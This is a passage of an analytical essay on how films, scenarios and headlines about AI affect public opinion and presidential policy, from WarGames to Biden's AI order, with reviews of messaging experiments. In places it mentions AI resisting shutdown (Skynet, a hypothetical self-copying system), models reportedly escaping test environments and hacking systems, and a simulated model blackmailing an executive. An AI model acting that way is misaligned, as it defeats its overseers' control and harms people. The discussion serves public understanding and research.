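The later group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by algorithms. Some thought using the real systems had shown how much the films exaggerated. Others drew the opposite conclusion and wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already talk so well. Students in the first group often assumed that AI would not match human creativity in the foreseeable future, but this assumption had almost disappeared by the second group.

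The groups were made up of different students, with only 30 in each, so some of the change may be due to chance. Constant news about AI may also have mattered as much as the students' own experience. Still, students who have tried a chatbot can reason from that experience and not only from films like *The Matrix*.

### The stories that are missing

Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious visions of a good society. Finn had already complained about missing stories in 2018, but he wanted stories about accountability, effective policy and public understanding of the technology. Bleeding Cool's *New York Times and Washington Post Have a Killer Robot Duel* quotes his remark that there are "almost none" of these, but many about AI's power and duplicity. A realistic drama about a regulator who investigates a faulty welfare algorithm would be the kind of story Finn wanted, but it would do little to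 provide the visions Vicsek and Pinter want.

The Future of Life Institute, which had frightened people with *Slaughterbots*, also pays for hopeful stories. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the institute's Emilia Javorsky recalls that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since sponsored a competition to imagine worlds in which AI helps people, and a contest for television scripts. It is unknown whether such stories make people better at planning for the future.

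*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) extends its argument from audiences to the technology and its makers. Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI, so those stories can influence how the models behave. Anthropic has trained some models on invented stories about AI assistants that give sound advice in ethically difficult situations. The claim that stories influence models could be true even if no film had ever changed a viewer's mind.

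Finn also accuses technologists of misreading dystopias. He asks why Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, when introducing a new version of ChatGPT. But Altman might understand the film and, like other viewers, want a computer with a warm voice without wanting the story's ending.

### A helpful robot

*Robot and Frank* is a film about an aging jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested whether watching it would make people more willing to use such a robot. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy about an inventor with a time machine. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

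Students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, but they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points immediately after the film and 0.12 two weeks later. With so few students, the 0.16-point difference is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

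Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect instead. The film made the idea of a care robot clearer by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point increase in how well students felt such robots fitted their own lives and principles, and each point of fit went with a 0.79-point increase in willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.30.

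Only the first step comes from random assignment, however. The students who thought robots fitted their lives may have been willing to use them before they saw any film. And if one path raised willingness by 0.30 when the overall rise was 0.16, other paths must have lowered it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new machine can also put people off. A student might picture a robot in her grandmother's kitchen for the first time and dislike the idea.

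A larger American survey likewise found no simple connection between science fiction and support for AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction. The Terminator films were the most common example, but only 35 people named them or Skynet. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others, and those who watched a lot of it did not become more or less supportive over the six months.

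Brewer and colleagues found that the effect of watching science fiction seemed to depend on how often people followed technology news and discussed technology. In their statistical model, each step up the four-step viewing scale went with attitudes to AI that were about 0.20 points more favourable, on a scale from 0 to 4, among people who followed the news almost daily but rarely discussed technology, and 0.25 points less favourable among those who discussed it almost daily but rarely followed the news. Perhaps friends who discuss technology remind each other of the frightening films, while the news, mostly positive about AI in 2020, brings the friendlier ones to mind. But adding all the combinations the researchers tested explained less than 1% more of the variation in attitudes, so the effect is small at best.

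The survey also predates ChatGPT. People who answered it in 2020 had to judge AI from Alexa, news reports and films. They would have far more direct experience with AI today.

### Evidence and illustration

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objects to using films even as a starting point for discussion, a mistake he calls generalizing from fictional evidence. When he brings up advanced AI, people often ask whether he means something like the Terminator. They don't believe the film is true, but they still treat it as an example of how things might go, then look for ways reality could differ.

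A screenwriter chose what happens in *The Terminator*, so its plot is not evidence of how a real military AI would behave. In probability theory, an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a military AI would turn on its makers. Hollywood would have made the film whether or not that is true, since a murderous machine is a good villain. The film therefore gives this person no reason to change their estimate, however many times they watch it.

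A film can also mislead by what it includes. *The Terminator* combines a computer that fights humanity with metal skeletons, time travel and a human resistance that has some hope of winning. The film doesn't indicate which parts are unrealistic, so a viewer who starts from it may reject the skeletons but keep the resistance, without asking whether people would have any chance against a much more intelligent opponent.

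The usual reply is that a story can explain a mechanism without proving that it will occur. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* lists several parts of the Terminator films that match serious arguments about AI. Skynet fights back when people try to switch it off, and a machine with almost any goal has some reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Skynet also attacks humans because they threaten its goals, and an arms race makes it hard for anyone to avoid building it. Other parts fit badly, since many viewers remember Skynet as malicious, while most people who worry about AI expect indifference, and a real system would hardly need androids.

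How well *The Terminator* works as a comparison for AI risk depends on the alternatives. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* advises readers to treat such comparisons as illustrations rather than arguments. *Followup on Terminator*, by a writer who had defended the film, explains that he was responding to the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. A cigarette company is real and shows how a business can profit from harm, but it is easy to imagine how to shut one down, so Skynet better illustrates the worry about losing control of a machine.

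Yudkowsky's objection and this reply are compatible. If a listener has never thought about why a machine might resist being switched off, the film can give her the idea in a minute. She may then reasonably change her estimate of the danger because she has understood a new argument, just as she might if she had read it in a textbook.

### "That's just the Terminator"

A film that makes an idea easy to grasp might also make it easy to laugh off. In 2013, a commenter on Duck of Minerva told Carpenter that the phrase "killer robots" sounded like a comic book, and that people with an interest in belittling the issue would take advantage of that. Carpenter answered that she had been testing for this possibility as well as for fear, and had found little effect in either direction.

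Carpenter's survey is the most direct evidence available, but it leaves room for doubt. The average can stay the same if a phrase frightens some people and amuses about as many others. Carpenter also asked whether people opposed the weapons, not whether they thought the weapons would ever exist, and someone might firmly oppose killer robots while believing they never will.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real dangers because those dangers resemble film plots. They did not measure this, and their interviews offer only hints. The students who put a machine uprising 150 years away had found a way to stop worrying about it. But they were not being complacent if they sincerely believed in that date, and nobody knows whether they would have chosen an earlier one without the films. The interviews also ended in early 2025. Finn's 2026 column opens with reports that AI models from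 several companies had escaped from their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems, so a student today could compare a warning with news as well as films.

A simple experiment could test the idea. Researchers would give everyone the same report of an AI system that copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. Some readers would see a photograph of the Terminator above the report, some would see a data centre, and some would see no picture. The researchers would then ask how likely such an event was within ten years, how much harm it could do, and whether the government should act. If people who knew the film rated the event as less likely after seeing the Terminator, but people who didn't know it showed no such drop, campaigners would have a good reason to ask newspapers for a different picture.

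Even then, the reactions that count might be those of the diplomats who negotiate treaties and the ministers who decide whether to sign them, not the public's. Carpenter watched people at this level of politics joke about science fiction, but someone can joke about the Terminator whether or not they take autonomous weapons seriously.

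## Three films seen by American presidents

Unlike most viewers, a president who sees a film about dangerous machines can ask a general whether the plot is possible and sign an order afterwards. Journalists have credited two films with influencing presidents' policies on computers: *WarGames* (1983) under Ronald Reagan and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) under Joe Biden. Reagan also saw *The Day After* (1983), a television film about nuclear war. It has nothing to do with AI, but it frightened a very large audience, and Reagan wrote down what he thought of it.

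### WarGames

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer, which the military has put in charge of its missiles, keeps playing after he stops and nearly launches them.

Reagan saw the film at Camp David on the evening of 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), the White House's official log of his movements and calls, lists the screening. Lawrence Lasker, a co-writer of the film whose family knew the Reagans, had arranged it.

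The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war. On 8 June Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms. He asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames*. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, while some of the legislators tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Kaplan calls the first presidential directive on computer security.

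Parts of this story have better support than others. The log confirms that Reagan met congressional leaders that morning about arms talks, but it doesn't record what anybody said. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for the weekend (1983) mentions horses, the weather and a steak cooked on hot coals, but not the film. The journalist Lou Cannon's 1991 biography had already described Reagan retelling the plot, but the exchange with Vessey comes from Kaplan, who kept many of his sources anonymous. *Dark Territory*, a review in the Washington Independent Review of Books, remarks of Kaplan's more spectacular revelations that "you either trust him or you don't".

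If Kaplan is right, officials answered only part of Reagan's question. He asked about "something like this", which could have meant the teenager or the computer. They took him to mean the teenager, and looked into whether an outsider could break into military systems. In Kaplan's account, nobody asks whether a computer might mistake a game for a war. The policy dealt with the break-in, which people could already carry out with a modem and a telephone line. The film's stipulated capability, a machine that can run a nuclear war by itself, had no influence on it.

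### Where the answer came from

Vessey could reply within a week because he gave the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had worked at the NSA. He knew it was getting into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and he assumed other countries could do the same to the United States.

Experts had worried about computer break-ins for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the think tank RAND, warned that once many people could use a computer remotely, a skilled intruder could get in and move between parts of the network. But the chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, asked his managers not to burden the project with security requirements. He said that would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane must carry twenty passengers for fifty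 miles.

Ware also advised the film's writers. The young hero finds NORAD's computer by having his modem dial every telephone number in an area until another modem answers. The writers doubted that the military would leave a computer connected to public lines, so they asked Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open.

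*WarGames* brought Reagan a warning that an expert had been giving for sixteen years. The check on its premise was less independent than it looks, because Latham and Ware were old friends, according to *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). Ware gave the idea to the screenwriters, the president got it from their film, and he then in effect asked Ware's friend for an opinion on it. Latham later became the main author of NSDD-145.

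### What was already under way

*Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government* (Warner, 2015) begins its history in 1965, and declassified papers show that officials were working on related policies in 1983. Reagan signed the *National Security Telecommunications Policy* (White House, 1983), which dealt with keeping communications working in wartime, on 13 June. That was only nine days after the screening, so officials had almost certainly started writing it before then.

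NSDD-145 grew out of an attempt to revise President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. A working group first met on 29 August 1983, and by early September it had a draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The draft included a warning about "unauthorized electronic access", a phrase that stayed in the final directive. In a covering note, a CIA official explained the work as a revision of Carter's policy and did not mention the film or Reagan's question. The official added that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, and that this was controversial.

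If *WarGames* changed the policy, its most likely effect was the addition of computers. But CIA papers from the following winter show that, despite Reagan's interest, the agency's deputy director got computer security removed from the draft. In February 1984 the CIA learned that the NSA had written a new version containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version".

The NSA may have won because people knew that the president cared about computers. The agency also had its own reasons for wanting computers included, since the directive gave it more to do. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final text of NSDD-145, begins with the observation that the distinction between telecommunications and computing had begun to disappear, which was a good technical argument for including computers. Officials also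 had a real case to consider, since in the summer of 1983 the FBI had traced break-ins at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere to a group of young people from Milwaukee.

The film probably made Reagan ask about computer security earlier than he otherwise would have, and it may have helped keep computers in the directive. Some new policy on protecting telecommunications would very likely have appeared anyway.

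Another problem is that presidents see many films and sign many documents, so a historian who starts from a policy has a fair chance of finding a film to match. The White House log shows that Reagan watched *Return of the Jedi* on 2 June and *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about vigilante judges, on 3 June, but nobody credits either film with prompting a directive. The reported question to Vessey makes the case for *WarGames* stronger than a match of dates alone would, so it matters how far one trusts Kaplan.

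GAO, the federal auditor, judged the directive a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But the directive gave a leading role in protecting American computers to an agency that was forbidden to spy on Americans. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sponsored a law to override it, which Reagan signed in January 1988. Kaplan writes that the subject then disappeared from high-level politics until real intrusions revived it in the 1990s, when senior officials had forgotten NSDD-145 or had never heard of it.

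### The Day After

*The Day After* follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, but Reagan had watched a tape at Camp David on the morning of 10 October. He wrote in his diary that day that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". He also noted that ABC hadn't sold any of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why.

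After seeing the film, Reagan wrote that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. He didn't conclude that his policy was wrong. On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". His secretary of state, George Shultz, would appear on ABC immediately after the broadcast, and the administration would say that the film showed why it had to continue its policy. Gizmodo likewise reads the diary as evidence that Reagan thought the film supported his policy.

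In his diary for 18 November, Reagan also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention, and he discussed with Shultz how to set up new channels to them. On the same day he had a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for a nuclear war, which he had requested in October 1981, two years before he saw the film. The diary gives no way to separate the film's effect on his thinking from the briefing's.

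Reagan reacted strongly to *The Day After* but did not change his policy. The film shows how terrible a nuclear war would be, which hardly anyone in 1983 disputed. People disagreed about how to prevent one. Some wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals, while Reagan believed that American weapons deterred a Soviet attack. The film made *L*, the harm in the earlier calculation, more vivid, but it gave viewers no reason to revise *r*, the share of the risk that either policy would remove.

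About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast, according to the Reagan Foundation's notes to the diary. Researchers at George Washington University polled people nationwide shortly before and after it, and found little change in their opinions on arms policy. Most viewers may have reacted as Reagan did, becoming sadder but keeping their views. But the same result would appear if supporters of a freeze and supporters of a deterrent had each found something in the film that made them surer of their position. Whether fear moves people to act may also depend on whether they think they can do anything.

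A comparison of opinion before and after a broadcast has other limits. Nobody assigned viewers at random to watch the film, and Shultz had a chance to respond to it the same evening. If the film alone had turned some viewers against Reagan's policy, and Shultz had won them back, a poll the next day would show no effect. The notes to Reagan's diary record that three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva in protest at the planned deployment of American missiles in Western Europe. Pollsters who waited a week to measure a more lasting effect would also have measured reactions to the walkout.

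### Mission: Impossible and Biden's executive order

Forty years later, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, Tom Cruise's team pursues the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped human control. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden had watched it "recently", and that it "helped inspire" him to sign an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023.

The source is Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with him and later described the evening to the Associated Press. Reed's claim is weaker than Fortune's. He said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The remark implies that Biden was probably worried already, and it doesn't link the film to the order. The story grew as other writers repeated it. Taylor Millard begins an opinion piece by suggesting that this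 may be the only executive order ever inspired by Tom Cruise, and adds that the film reportedly left the president "shaken".

Reed also said that Biden had been struck by fake AI images of himself and his dog, and by what voice cloning could do with a few seconds of recorded speech. These may have mattered more than the Entity, because the technology was real and had been used to fake pictures of him. The film could have reinforced their effect, since the Entity imitates a teammate's voice to mislead Cruise's character. The order called for standards for new AI models and for watermarks on AI-generated content. Watermarks may help people recognise fake images, but they are not much use against a rogue AI.

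On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing the executive order. The film could have affected the order's content or Biden's enthusiasm for it, but it is unlikely to have prompted the decision to start work unless he saw it before the public did.

Reed was not a neutral witness, because he led the creation of the order, according to a profile called *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. He had good reason to tell an entertaining story the week it came out, since it was a long administrative document that might otherwise get little attention. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* puts it at about 20,000 words. Cameron Kerry, writing for Brookings, a Washington think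 tank, thought it might be the longest and most detailed executive order in history, with work for almost every federal department and deadlines of less than a year.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. By then agencies had written many of the guidelines and reports it required. A president can issue or revoke an executive order without a vote in Congress.

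### What a president can check

Anyone who saw *WarGames* in June 1983 could wonder whether NORAD had left a telephone line open, but few could find out. Reagan reportedly had an answer in a week, from people with access to secret information. He could also ask without harming his career, whereas a junior official who retold the plot of a teenage thriller at a meeting on nuclear arms might have got smiles and no answer.

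This advantage depends on the film's premise. Latham could check the premise of *WarGames* because it concerned existing computers and telephone lines. *The Day After* gave officials little to check, since they already knew what a warhead would do to a city. They could not establish in a week, or perhaps ever, whether more missiles made war less likely. Deterrence depends on what foreign leaders think, and both sides of the argument would predict a year without war.

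The Entity presents a third kind of difficulty because, although Biden's staff could confirm that software can clone a voice, no one could inspect a machine that didn't exist. Officials can still divide such a premise into smaller claims and test the ones about present systems. For example, they could test whether a current model can find a way into a protected network, copy itself to another computer, or behave differently when it appears to be under test. Positive results on all of these wouldn't prove that an Entity is coming, but they would give a president better grounds for concern than the film does. Negative results would be a reason for less concern.

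The same method works for written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance has read. It takes some discipline, because the most memorable part of a story is often impossible to test.

### Thirty years of cyber disasters

In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that Washington has been through this many times, with poor results. Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, was responding to a report by the news site Axios that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe. The companies thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that would cut off banking, the internet or even power and water, and they expected it within six to twelve months. They were also hurrying to brief members of Congress.

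Lawson calls this the replay of an old script. Scenario writers treat the disaster as inevitable and predict that the government will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Reporters then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the danger, reasoning that serious people wouldn't rehearse for a trivial threat. In the 1990s RAND turned "the day after" into an official planning method. One of its exercises, published in 1996, imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson notes that the United States is now at war with Iran and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

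He also complains that scenarios serve the organisations that produce them, much as a security company's research helps to sell its products, and that they take attention away from other dangers. *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) claims that stories of technological doom helped to distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s. Some people who blur fact and fiction are not AI enthusiasts. The main example in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) is a post about AI agents and American banks by Gary Marcus, who had dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction.

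Lawson is right that a scenario is not evidence, and that repeating it for thirty years doesn't make it more probable. How much thirty years without a cyber catastrophe counts against the warnings depends on how likely people said one was. If the chance had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through thirty years without one would have been only about 4% (0.9^30). At 2% a year, it would have been about 55%. The thirty years are therefore strong evidence against repeated claims that disaster was close, but weak evidence against the view that it was unlikely but worth preparing for. They are also a weaker guide to the future if AI makes attacks easier. People will at least be able to check the companies' prediction of six to twelve months by the autumn of 2027.

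The claim about distraction is harder to assess, because one would have to show that officials who worried about computers in the late 1990s would otherwise have spent the time on terrorism, and that this would have made a difference. Lawson also puts too much weight on Reagan's diary. According to Lawson, Reagan wrote there that *The Day After* helped to change his views on nuclear war, but in the entry after watching the film, Reagan wrote that he was depressed and wanted a deterrent.

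The story of *WarGames* is the best answer to Lawson. Reagan asked whether the film's premise was realistic rather than treating it as evidence, and Vessey's answer rested on what officials knew about real networks. If Latham had reported that military computers had no outside lines, the matter could have ended there. A scenario can be useful in this way even if every event in it is invented, as long as somebody checks the premise before acting. Lawson accepts that governments should make contingency plans, and he thinks that some political scientists have made war games more rigorous.

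But *WarGames* also supports his suspicion about who benefits. Latham, who had worked at the NSA, confirmed the danger and then wrote a directive that gave the agency more power. Congress later decided that the directive had gone too far. Latham was right that outsiders could break into American computers, but that didn't make the NSA the right agency to protect them, and Reagan hadn't asked Vessey about that.

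## Experiments with stories and headlines about AI harm

Reagan's actions after *WarGames* will always have several possible explanations, because researchers can't randomly assign presidents to watch a film. Ordinary readers are easier to experiment on, and since 2023 several teams have given them short texts about AI harm and measured what changed.

### One victim or many

People tend to feel more sympathy for one person in trouble than for thousands described only by a number, and they are more willing to help. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Ward and colleagues (2024), in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether the effect extends to concern about AI. They wrote short stories, partly with ChatGPT, about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story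 followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

Concern rose after every story. But everyone read about an AI harm, so the effect of the stories can't be separated from the effect of people guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Comparing the two versions avoids this problem. Stories about one victim raised concern more than the statistical ones, but only by 0.06 points (b = -.06, negative because the team coded the statistical version higher).

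The 0.06-point difference is tiny. It is the same as if six readers in every hundred moved up one point because their story had an individual victim, and the rest didn't change their answers. It equals 1.5% of the range of a five-point scale, or 1% of the range of a seven-point scale. The difference is statistically significant (p = .016), but with almost 1,800 readers, even differences too small to matter much to a campaigner can be significant.

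Ward and colleagues also asked why the individual stories worked better. Readers had rated how vivid their story was and how controllable the risk seemed. A mediation analysis splits an effect into the part explained by such a rating and the part that isn't. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 effect, and perceived control for almost none. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

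The data can't support such a strong conclusion. The margin of error on the remaining 0.02 extends to about 0.07, which is larger than the whole effect. As in the study of *Robot and Frank*, only the first step was randomized, so a reader who was already upset about deepfakes may have called the story vivid because it upset her. To test vividness, the team would need to keep the victim the same and vary only the amount of sensory detail.

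The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical story; the others came from news reports. A nerve agent is more frightening than a biased camera whether or not the story is true, so this result may not mean that hypothetical stories are more compelling than real ones.

In its practical advice, the team goes beyond its results by suggesting that people will grasp the danger more easily if they imagine AI systems earning money, renting more computers and growing into a "population" of billions than if they imagine someone asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test either example, and neither has a victim.

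### Headlines about extinction

Many people who study the present harms of AI, such as bias and misinformation, complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024.

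Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that all three sets would have the same tone.

The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31 points, or about 3%. The ten-point result was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, as they had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

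The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so a reader could agree because she expected a catastrophe or because she only thought one was possible. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. But the effect they report on extinction comes from the combined question. Readers may have come to believe that AI could cause extinction without thinking it much more likely that anyone would build such a system.

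Only one result supports the critics' concern that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, such readers did rate the impact of immediate harms lower than the control group did, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed significance after correction. This might be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program looks less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher than the control group's.

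People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

A rating scale is a weak test of distraction, however, because people can rate every danger highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers and parliamentary committees do have to choose, because their space and time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis for individuals. It considers the question still open for institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited.

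Headlines also differ from scenarios in that they include a danger but not how it would come about, and they have no character like Marit for readers to care about. The Halden scenario might have a larger effect than five headlines because it includes the steps leading to the danger, or a smaller effect because a sceptic can reject any of those steps.

### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a group of campaigners (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. They picked the message most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to.

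Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, with children also near the top. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The team works for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank CFG, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to involve the public in AI risk. All of them want the public to demand stronger rules, and they say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had little reason to want those warnings to fail. But by the time they reported the test, they had a theory about why such warnings would fail, and they presented the results as validating it.

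The paper uses "mobilize" to mean what people said would move them to act. It gave them no chance to act, such as a petition to sign. The method also produces only a ranking, which could be the same whether all 18 messages would have sent people to their representative's office or none would. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme might therefore worry many workers without leading many of them to write to Congress.

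Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, the middle of the scale. Perhaps better-written messages could have raised the average for existential risk by as much.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction fails to move people: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. They think the second reason makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the idea that most people shut out the message, because their readers did change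 their answers after reading about extinction. Even so, people who take extinction more seriously may still prefer to sign a petition about their child's chatbot.

*The Day After* is a problem for the team's argument because they count it as a success although it was about mass death. They argue that in 1983 many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, so nuclear war was not as remote from experience as an AI takeover is. This may well be true of how viewers felt, but polls before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions on arms policy, so the film is a weak example of mobilisation.

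### Seven pages of warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like descriptions of AI ("the model thinks") change people's views. The study was not about AI harm, but its texts were the longest in these experiments. Americans without a background in computing were given seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or plainer wording. The wording made little or no difference, much as the phrase "killer robots" had made little difference in Carpenter's survey.

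To check that a text could change anyone's views in a single session, the researchers added a fifth packet, "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of AI's dangers, and a report by the AI company Anthropic. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI model in a simulation threatened to reveal an executive's affair, so the packet mixed argument, news and something close to a scenario.

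Of the 100 people who received this packet, 97 passed a reading test. Afterwards, their ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and 37 times more likely if faith in safety testing had changed than if it hadn't.

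Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday readers separately, comparing their answers before and after reading. The other four groups are a useful comparison because they answered the same questions.

| Packet | Humans may lose control of AI | Safety testing works | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
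| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |

In the first column, people who had just read about catastrophe seem slightly less worried about losing control than before, probably because the researchers changed the questions on this topic. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may have increased their fear of losing control.

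Answers to the questions about safety testing also changed, but answers to the question about society did not. On the two topics where answers changed, the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point below the others, after adjusting for starting points. This shift was larger than the one the headlines produced. Its cause is hard to identify because the packet was long, came from respected sources and included an experiment with a real model, and any of these might have mattered more than the prospect of doom.

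There was moderate evidence that the packet left readers' views roughly unchanged on whether users or developers are responsible for AI's mistakes, and on a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers. Hou and colleagues report strong evidence that readers used more human-like language about AI afterwards, but the Bayes factor they print, 2.67, is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

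### A story about your own life

If people care most about dangers that touch their own lives, a writer could put the reader into the story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program to do this. It deals with science funding and satellite security rather than AI risk, but those subjects also seem remote to most people.

Participants filled in a form about their lives. The program used their answers to write a story opening in which, for example, a payment fails on the way home because someone has attacked the satellites. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the program suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore. For comparison, other participants read a ready-made story on the same general subject, or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

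The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to American training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about the satellites. Effects are in standard deviations:

| | Closeness, compared with ready-made story | Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | Policy attitudes, compared with ready-made story | Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing |
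|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

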